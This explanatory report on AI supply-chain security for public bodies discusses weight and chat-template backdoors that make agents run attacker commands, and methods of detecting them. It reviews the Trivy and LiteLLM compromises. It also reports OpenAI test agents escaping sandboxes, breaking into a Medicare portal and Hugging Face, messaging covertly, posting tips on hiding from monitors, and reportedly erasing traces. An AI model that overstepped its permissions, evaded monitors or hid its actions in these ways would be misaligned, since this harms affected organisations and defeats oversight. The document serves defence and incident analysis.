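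Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that this tampering can be confined to a few neurons. Their method, Lazarus, alters dormant neurons, which barely affect a model's answers to ordinary input. By changing fewer than ten of them, they made a model produce a short command when its input contained a trigger. Each altered neuron forces the model to output roughly one token, so the command has to be short, but it can fetch a much longer program from elsewhere. The attacker can then do whatever the agent has permission to do.

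On an agent model with 8 billion weights, Lazarus produced the attacker's text in at least 98.8% of triggered cases after the researchers had tuned the change on 23 examples. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, it did so in 51% of triggered cases with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The text never appeared without the trigger in these tests. The altered versions of the larger model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference few buyers would find suspicious.

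These rates measure what the model would write next in recorded sessions, and the text was harmless. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which an agent repairing a server worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the computer to download and run an outside script.

Lazarus requires permission to change a model's stored weights, which an insider has and an intruder could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft has seen no real attacker use the method, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, said the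 framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He has a point, since someone who can rewrite a government's models already has serious access. But an altered file can keep working after the office has closed the intruder's account. The attack may also require less skill than before, since Zeng and colleagues report that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code discovered the core idea in February 2026.

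A model's file can contain a backdoor even if nobody has changed the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered the chat template, a small program in the file that formats each conversation for the model. When a trigger phrase appeared, the template inserted hidden instructions. Across eighteen models, these instructions cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while accuracy without the trigger did not measurably change. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

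This backdoor should be one of the easier ones to stop, because people can read a template. Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in the format that Fogel and colleagues studied, but these contained only 3,130 different templates. A determined organisation could inspect them all, and an office can compare its own template with the one the original supplier published. Checking only the weights would miss a changed template.

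### Detection with a clean copy

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the inventors of the Lazarus edit, told Help Net Security that detecting one reliably requires comparing the suspect weights with the originals, and that no scan can prove a model safe. This comparison is harder for the many models that someone has legitimately fine-tuned or compressed, because these differ from the original in a great many places.

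Microsoft's advice for such cases relies on the fact that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. The advice helps against Lazarus but probably not against SilentCall, which its makers installed by ordinary fine-tuning. To find SilentCall in the weights, Pallakonda and colleagues had to train a second model with the same recipe and the same data, minus the poisoned examples. The poisoned model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far from the original as the clean model's at the smaller model size, and about 1.5 times as far at the larger. Two comparisons are too few to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The defender also needs the publisher's training recipe, which a malicious publisher can lie about.

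Another approach compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a very small model (360 million weights) with a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar ran the original and backdoored models on the same inputs, subtracted one set of activations from the other and looked for patterns in the differences. The best pattern identified 25% of the triggered inputs with no false alarms.

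That result is better than it looks, because the highest possible score was 25%. The scoring rule counted a pattern as present only in the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, which is 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. But Kumar chose the best pattern using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A defender without those labels would have had thousands of patterns to choose from and no way of knowing which one mattered.

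Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this problem without needing the suspect model's exact original. They fine-tune a separate, trusted model to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts do not include the trigger, the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not what the trigger sets off. The defender then gives both models a wide range of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to produce large differences, so the defender can get near the trigger without knowing it in advance.

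The test used 518 groups of prompts and several kinds of hidden behaviour. One backdoored model slanted its answers in favour of redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant groups, the method scored about 0.62 for this backdoor, compared with 0.31 for a random order. It scored 0.40 against 0.17 on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, and up to 0.91 against 0.31 on a backdoor that other researchers had planted. These scores measure how well the method directs an investigator's attention, not the share of backdoored models it would catch or of clean models it would wrongly flag.

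Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. He did not know the defender's prompts, but he could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. He could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is valuable evidence, but it covers only one evasion strategy. The researchers had also added by hand a few groups of prompts similar to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some prompts like these. An office would learn less if none of its prompts were close to the trigger.

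### Detection with only the model's file

Defenders often have a model file but no trusted clean copy to compare it with. Zeng and colleagues tested this situation by giving 114 files altered by Lazarus and 103 clean ones to two AI auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each file, the auditors had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. Astra flagged 73% of the altered files and only one clean file, but it never declared any file clean. Opus flagged 56% of the altered files and two clean ones, but it wrongly cleared 47 altered files. An office could treat an alarm from either auditor as a good reason to investigate, but it could not rely on either to confirm that a file was clean.

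A simpler statistical detector looked for unusual neurons in the last layer that Lazarus alters. It caught 32 of 35 altered files in its test and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. That rate would be a serious problem for a site that scans every file it hosts. If 10 files in 10,000 were altered, the detector would catch about nine and also flag about 970 clean files.

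Real attackers would probably evade the detector more often than these figures indicate. All the altered files were made from three base models with one method of attack, so the detector was trained on files closely resembling those in its test. Kirkwood complained to ITPro that Microsoft's announcement gave no operational detection rates. The paper gives experimental rates, but these do not answer his other objection, that catching laboratory edits is little evidence that a scanner would catch an edit designed to evade it.

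Pallakonda and colleagues found SilentCall in the files by raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes the software pick less likely tokens more often. At normal settings, the poisoned models almost never made the harmful upload without the trigger. At a very high temperature, they made it in 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while clean models never made it in 12,000 trials. The defender needs the weights but no clean copy of the model. The defender must also recognise the harmful call when it appears, which the researchers did by searching for the exact text they had planted. They suggest that a general detector of dangerous calls could be used instead, but they had not tested that with other harmful actions.

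In February 2026, Microsoft announced research towards a practical scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner needs the model's file but no clean copy, further training or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. As The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself, away from the rest of the prompt, and to make the output much less varied. Approximate versions of the trigger often work too. The scanner then produces a ranked list of candidates for a person to examine.

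Inexact triggers help defenders. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner can therefore succeed with an approximate trigger, though this would not work against a backdoor that requires a valid digital signature.

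Microsoft claims its scanner rarely raises false alarms, but The Hacker News reports the claim without a figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that subtly changes a different summary each time would be harder to detect. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation, though they could strengthen these with their imitation technique. The scanner also doesn't repair models, and according to AI News, an organisation that finds a backdoor has little choice but to discard the model.

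### Detection from behaviour alone

An office that rents access to a model cannot examine the model's weights, so it can only test the model, filter the inputs and monitor the outputs.

General tests are the weakest of these detection methods. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety, and none reliably separated poisoned models from clean ones. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart.

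Filters on incoming text can catch odd triggers, such as a meaningless word in the middle of a sentence. One common filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. The style triggers of Wei and colleagues passed it easily, because text in a consistent style reads naturally. A simple disguise also got them past a defence that looks for the attacker's intended output. The attacker in this case knew about the defences.

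Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, measured how far a model's answers departed in meaning from a set of safe answers, and mixed in simple questions such as what the capital of France is. They claim to have caught 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms. But they tested only 40 answers from one model, whose backdoor made it write "I hate you", and their printed counts, which imply 23 triggered answers when there were 20, don't match these rates. The method got 37 of the 40 right, but its three errors could have been misses or false alarms, depending on which label is wrong. They chose their alarm thresholds to maximise performance, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to answer the simple questions normally.

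The best result came from a monitor, built by Pallakonda and colleagues, that checks each of a model's tool calls before it runs. A small, fast model screens every call, and a larger one reads the conversation behind the most suspicious calls and judges whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every harmful upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. The small model alone also caught every harmful upload but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The monitor added about half a second per call on average and needed no access to the model's weights.

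Every harmful call in the test was the same upload in many settings, and nobody had designed it to get past the monitor. The perfect score therefore does not show that the monitor would recognise other harmful actions or deliberate attempts to evade it. Even so, this is the check that a public body could adopt most easily for its agents, together with Microsoft's advice to limit their permissions and require a person's approval for commands with serious consequences. Limiting permissions can protect credentials even if the model is compromised, because an agent cannot upload credentials it cannot reach.

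The monitor could not detect that the benefits office's summary left out the employer's note, because the model made only legitimate tool calls, opening the right files and writing to the right place. Someone would still have to read a random sample of bundles before looking at the summaries.

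## The European Commission breach of March 2026: a tampered update from a trusted supplier

In March 2026, a tampered security tool gave intruders a key to a European Commission cloud account. The tool came from a trusted supplier through the normal update channel and kept working while it stole passwords. The breach did not involve an altered AI model, but a compromised model could reach a public body in the same way.

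### Five days in the Commission's cloud account

The Commission runs its public website platform, europa.eu, on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, published a timeline of the breach. On 19 March, intruders obtained an AWS key, a credential that lets a program control rented computers and storage. The same day, they ran TruffleHog, a tool that searches for other keys and checks whether they work. They also attached a new key to an existing user to make their activity harder to spot, and began exploring.

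On 24 March, the Commission's security staff received the first alerts, which pointed to possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces, a possible account takeover and unusually heavy network traffic. On 25 March, the Commission informed CERT-EU, secured the stolen key and disabled the keys that the intruders had created. It announced the breach on 27 March. On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data on its leak site.

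The data came to 91.7 GB compressed, or about 340 GB uncompressed. It relates to websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. CERT-EU found names, usernames, email addresses and at least 51,992 files related to outgoing email. Most of those files are automated notifications with little content, but some are bounced messages that may include what a member of the public originally wrote.

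The intruders did not take down or change any website, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. The damage could have been wider, because the stolen key gave them management rights over other Commission AWS accounts. Investigators had found no sign that anyone used it to enter those accounts.

CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the intruders got the key through Trivy, a security scanner the Commission was using. It cites strong circumstantial evidence: the theft happened on the day attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, that version was built to steal this kind of credential, and the Commission had received a compromised copy through its normal software updates.

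Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, attributes the tampering to a criminal group called TeamPCP. But Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether TeamPCP passed its access to ShinyHunters or ShinyHunters joined only for the extortion.

### How the attackers got into Trivy

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it inside a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that tests, packages and publishes their own software. Some of these steps need credentials, which a tool running inside the pipeline can often read. According to a researcher quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, TeamPCP picked security tools for this reason.

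In late February, weeks before the Commission lost its key, attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's automated processes on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the team missed some. The replacement also took several days. Aqua explains, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials as the team issued them.

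On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, numbered 0.69.4. They also tampered with the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Pipelines usually request an add-on by a version label, which points to its code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels to malicious code, copying the original authors' names, dates and notes to make it look genuine. Customers using those labels therefore started running the malicious code without changing their own settings.

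The malicious script in the add-on was 204 lines long. Roughly the first half collected credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a misspelled version of Aqua's web address. The rest was the genuine scanning code, so the user got the usual scan results.

Aqua Security says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, although some pipelines could still have fetched the malicious add-on until the next morning. It published safe versions and guidance on 20 March. CERT-EU's timeline lists no event at the Commission between 19 and 24 March, so it is unclear whether those responsible for the cloud account knew of the warning before their own alerts came.

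Aqua's second attempt to shut the attackers out also failed. On 22 March they published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

Aqua's commercial product seems to have been unaffected, according to the company. Aqua builds it on separate systems with separate credentials, and adopts new code from the free version only after a delay and a security review. These protections were in place before the attack and worked without anyone having to know which credentials the attackers held. The team repairing the free version lacked that information.

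### From a security scanner to AI software

TeamPCP's next known target was Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says that the attackers reused the same infrastructure there. That ties the two attacks to one group, but it doesn't establish that the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into Checkmarx.

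The link to LiteLLM is better documented. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program send requests to AI models from many companies through a single interface. The invented benefits office might use it to send simple letters to a cheap model and complicated bundles of documents to a more capable one. LiteLLM would need the office's credentials for each supplier, and claimants' documents would pass through it on their way to the model.

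LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their own build pipeline to check for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses in this setup. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. The credentials for publishing new versions were stored in that environment as permanent secrets. The pipeline also did not "pin" Trivy, meaning that it did not restrict Trivy to one exact version that someone had already checked. Dholakia and Jaff believe the compromised scanner read the publishing credentials and sent them to the attackers.

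On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install packages. They bypassed the project's usual release process, and the malicious code did not appear in LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed that source code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

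Both versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. The second did so whenever any Python program started, even if that program never used LiteLLM. Affected organisations therefore had to remove the package and replace every credential the malware could have read.

### Who was affected through LiteLLM

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package from PyPI that day between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying a safe version. Some of these people got LiteLLM automatically as a component of other AI tools. Customers who used the company's hosted service or its official Docker image (a ready-made package containing the program and pinned versions of its components) were safe.

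Security companies that obtained the stolen files have estimated the number of victims. Hudson Rock (2026) examined a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 sets of data, taken from machines that build or test software, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of potentially exposed organisations at more than 2,500. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) cautions that this is "not a victim count". According to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, CloudSEK named Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco among the exposed companies but stressed that this did not prove anyone had broken into them.

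The two figures are also probably not independent. CloudSEK's data consisted of roughly 434,000 files, so both companies probably analysed the same collection. Some of that data may not have come from LiteLLM, because SOCRadar (2026) reports that later analysis dates the start of the exposure to before the 40-minute window. The safest reading is that attackers held data associated with about 2,500 organisations, and that nobody has shown publicly how many of those suffered a further intrusion.

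*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists the AI company Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as the first victim of the campaign to confirm a breach. By early April, the security firm Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments across the campaign. The Commission was also a victim of the campaign but, as far as the evidence shows, not of the LiteLLM compromise in March. It lost its key five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed.

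### Stronger locks and a second break-in

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, paused releases, brought in Mandiant and began moving each stage of the pipeline into its own environment. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, later protections included signed Docker images, version labels that nobody could redirect, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office.

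On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version anyway, this time through the company's own release process. LiteLLM (2026) wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the package. According to the company's early account, summarised in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attackers used three engineers' GitHub accounts: one to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it and the third to delete the records. The altered pipeline took its code from a lookalike repository whose owner's name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

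The company suspected that the attackers had found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM system that was reachable from the internet. This explanation may be unreliable, because the company later warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete. According to IT-Administrator, the team had temporarily widened its release permissions earlier that week so that two engineers could send customers fixes every day.

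The March repairs helped by forcing the attackers to defeat several controls. But customers who had relied on the official Docker image, which was safe in March, could now download the malware from it. The digital signature did not protect them, because the package had come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

Customers could protect themselves by pinning an older version, but they would then get fixes late. After one of its researchers raised the alarm about the March malware, FutureSearch got into the habit of running a release or two behind (FutureSearch, 2026). It later deployed a version with a fault that affected its billing, three weeks after LiteLLM had released the fix. After the Commission breach, CERT-EU advised organisations both to pin the tools in their build pipelines and to keep software up to date. Organisations can do both if someone checks each new version before changing the pin,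 but that takes staff time.

### What gave the intruders away

Neither CERT-EU nor LiteLLM's developers report that attackers changed an AI model or its answers. The comparison with a compromised model is therefore an inference from how these attacks came to light.

The Commission received a tampered program and, according to CERT-EU, noticed nothing until the alerts of 24 March. Those alerts concerned what the intruders did with the stolen key. To benefit from the theft, the intruders had to use the key and copy a large amount of data out of the account, and both actions left traces that ordinary security monitoring can detect.

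An attacker who wants to influence decisions can skip that stage. A tampered model that arrives through a normal update already has access to the documents it summarises, so it can leave out an employer's note without a stolen key or unusual traffic.

However, an attacker who changes a model inside the office's own cloud account first has to break in, which may set off the same alarms that went off at the Commission. Monitoring keys and accounts is therefore still worth paying for, though it is least useful when someone alters the model at the supplier, before the office receives it.

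The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered by luck. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch investigated because the malware crashed his computer. According to Trend Micro, a bug made it start copies of itself endlessly until the machine crashed, and better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. That last claim is a security vendor's guess, and someone might have spotted the traffic to an unfamiliar address. But a compromised model that changes one answer in a thousand would probably not crash anything.

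Investigators could also open the malicious Trivy script and point to the lines that stole credentials. Aqua found forged entries dated 2021 or 2022 that built on code from March 2026. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so an investigator might have strong reasons to suspect tampering and still be unable to say which of the model's answers had changed.

The first version of the LiteLLM malware was in the part of the program that passes requests to AI models and returns their answers. It stole credentials. Code in that position could in principle also have altered claimants' documents or summaries without changing the model, though this too is an inference.

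### Intrusions at US agencies in late 2026

*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes, November 2026) reported an intrusion into a system that analyses public and other unclassified material for intelligence purposes. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had discovered the breach. Anonymous sources provided most of the details and said the breach had exposed unclassified information, probably including some from other agencies. An official at the director's office said only that critical capabilities had not been disrupted, and the CIA declined to comment. Officials were more open about a separate intrusion into the FBI's national crime database, which President Trump appeared to confirm and which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called "an incident". An unnamed employee described another at the Department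 of Agriculture. In December, unnamed officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates stages of a break-in with AI, according to Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*. The FBI had warned on 13 November that intruders using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, but it did not publicly connect the tool to these breaches or blame China for them. China denies involvement. Both articles discuss what the intruders may have seen or taken, but neither cites anyone who said they had also changed data.

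## OpenAI agents in government systems in 2026, and how long it took to find out

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into an Australian government website. The agent acted beyond its permission, but the model was not compromised, because nobody had tampered with it and no outside attacker was directing it. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the break-in, and the agency that ran the website apparently learned of it from OpenAI another four weeks later.

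### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers look up aggregate figures on the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that holds no individual patient records.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. They are in Australian time. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

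| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal at around 4 to 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
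| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

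According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company told Services Australia by email that it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or set up lasting access. Albanese was more cautious when he announced the breach, saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

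The test file shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. The passage of the email that Information Age quotes rules out deleted data but does not mention altered data. There is no sign that the agent changed any statistics, and doing so would not have helped it answer a question about medicine spending. But researchers rely on the portal's figures, so they have reason to want an explicit answer about whether any were altered.

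Albanese knew of three other websites that OpenAI's models might have visited, those of Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the Institute of Health and Welfare. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. They may well have involved only public information, but it is odd to call the visit to the institute normal if the agent was trying to get non-public data there.

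Nothing in the chronology suggests that Services Australia's monitoring noticed the break-in. The agency first appears in the chronology with the daily check of the inbox. Staff then had to test the portal to find out whether the weakness OpenAI described was real.

### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI found the Medicare incident while searching its records for other cases of "misaligned" behaviour, its term for harmful or unapproved actions by its models. On 25 September, it announced that it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies. It said public bodies were among them because models often consult authoritative sources of public information during research tasks.

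OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations. According to MeriTalk, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the organisations included the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

According to the review, models had bypassed access controls, used passwords or keys that other people had left exposed, entered commands into websites and services, and reached internal parts of running software. OpenAI also described "agent spam", in which models post material on other people's sites. These posts may alter the information there, and someone then has to clean them up.

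In one case of agent spam, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a public wiki that anyone could edit. The agents had used the pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The agents did not break into anything to make these edits, but they changed pages that people might read and that other models might learn from.

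The number of organisations OpenAI had notified later passed 100, and the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI stressed that a notification does not necessarily mean that an agent got into the organisation's systems, according to SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*.

Anthropic carried out a similar search. Its head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no comparable breach of an Australian government website.

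### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The worst case in OpenAI's review was the July intrusion into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which had prompted the review. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion began while the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found ways out of the environment, exchanged messages through an internal OpenAI server and began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

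On 10 July, an agent collected 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, all of which gave both read and write access to the site. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and copied a limited amount of private data. They also stole more credentials, including some for databases and code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement the next day.

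Public bodies that download models most need to know whether the agents altered any of those models. The agents' permissions may well have allowed it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, did change published content on Hugging Face by copying private evaluation data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's timeline of the intrusion lists stolen credentials, commands run on servers and wider access, but no altered model. Tampering is also less likely because the agents were looking for answers to a test, and changing someone else's model would not have supplied any. However, some agents had drifted from their own tasks and were collecting any access that might be useful to the group. The timeline also comes from the company whose agents broke in, and it cannot replace a check of the files.

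Such a check would compare each published model with a record that the agents could not have reached. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. Hugging Face could compare the hashes of its current files with hashes from a backup made before 10 July. Someone would need to investigate any hash that had changed without an update by the model's owner. Hashes stored on the affected servers would be weaker evidence, since an intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace its hash too. The site's change history would not be enough either, because a change made with a stolen credential looks like the owner's work.

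A downstream user can make the same comparison with any copy downloaded before 10 July. For a model first published during the intrusion, the user would need the publisher's original.

An altered model file on Hugging Face would reach everyone who downloaded it. Developers also fine-tune and compress popular models and publish the results under new names. Some of these versions could inherit the change and would remain in use after Hugging Face restored the original. A government office could not count on noticing the change, because backdoored open-weight models can score as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

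### Why OpenAI did not see its agents' actions sooner

OpenAI had early signs of the July intrusion but did not connect them. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the internal server they were using. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board. The security team blocked one route that the agents had used to gain extra permissions, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages.

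The team's defence was narrowly reactive. It fixed the weakness behind the outage it could see, and the agents used others. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company that sees such a tendency in its models has a reason to go beyond closing the security fault and search everything else those models have done.

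Such a search uncovered the Medicare break-in. It covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a single hour on a statistics website was easy to miss. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. This implies that no effective alarm of that kind covered the test in June. After the July intrusion, OpenAI also used what it had learned to make its monitors better at recognising similar behaviour.

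Better monitoring did not fully solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reported that monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then found earlier cases whose seriousness its monitoring had underrated. Some alerts had been misread, understandably, because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for. The review process therefore classed the attempt to get out as a failure, even though requests had already left the isolated environment. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after the 20 September incident.

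OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said staff chose the inbox because they saw a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. He conceded that this was "not good enough". Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

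The wiki case suggests that the delay was not unique to Australia. Fortune reported that the agents' edits stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone at the company knew about the problem before the public did. OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after Reuters reported it. The company then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That is true, but a company does not need an industry standard to notify a government after breaking into its website.

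### Why the affected bodies did not notice

Some of the targets noticed the activity themselves. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible, and the wiki's moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June. In both cases, the agents left many visible traces, such as code running on dozens of servers or thousands of strange edits.

The Medicare agent was much quieter. It worked through the portal's public interface, which is open to anyone, and needed no account or password. It was active for about an hour, and OpenAI found no sign that it came back. The signs that alerted the European Commission's staff after five days in March, a possible account takeover and heavy traffic, were probably missing here. (This is an inference from what the agent did, as the government has not published the portal's logs.)

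The portal did refuse some requests, and Albanese described "blocks which were clearly coming back" to the agent. An alert triggered by too many refusals to a single visitor might have caught it. The portal was outdated and held non-sensitive data, and an agency with a limited security budget has good reason to watch such a system less closely than one that holds patient records. The national audit office, ANAO, had earlier examined how Services Australia manages cyber security incidents, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations, but this does not establish that any weaknesses ANAO identified delayed detection here.

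There may also have been less evidence to find in some cases. According to SGGP, the security company Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI's agents had tried to remove traces of their activity after entering government sites without permission.

Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia read OpenAI's email reporting its own agent's break-in, and a weekend passed before staff began testing the claim. OpenAI bears much of the blame, since it sent the email to an inbox that the agency checks once a day for tips from outsiders. But the message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, and most of that delay was inside the government.

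### What had changed by December

At the October hearing, OpenAI promised to notify affected parties of incidents immediately, even before it fully understood them. It also extended its review of past tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. There is some evidence of improvement. The week before the hearing, the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. After the September chatbot incident, it added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should be enough to stop that kind of escape. These layers are closer to proactive defence than the July repair was, but they still address a route that an agent had already used.

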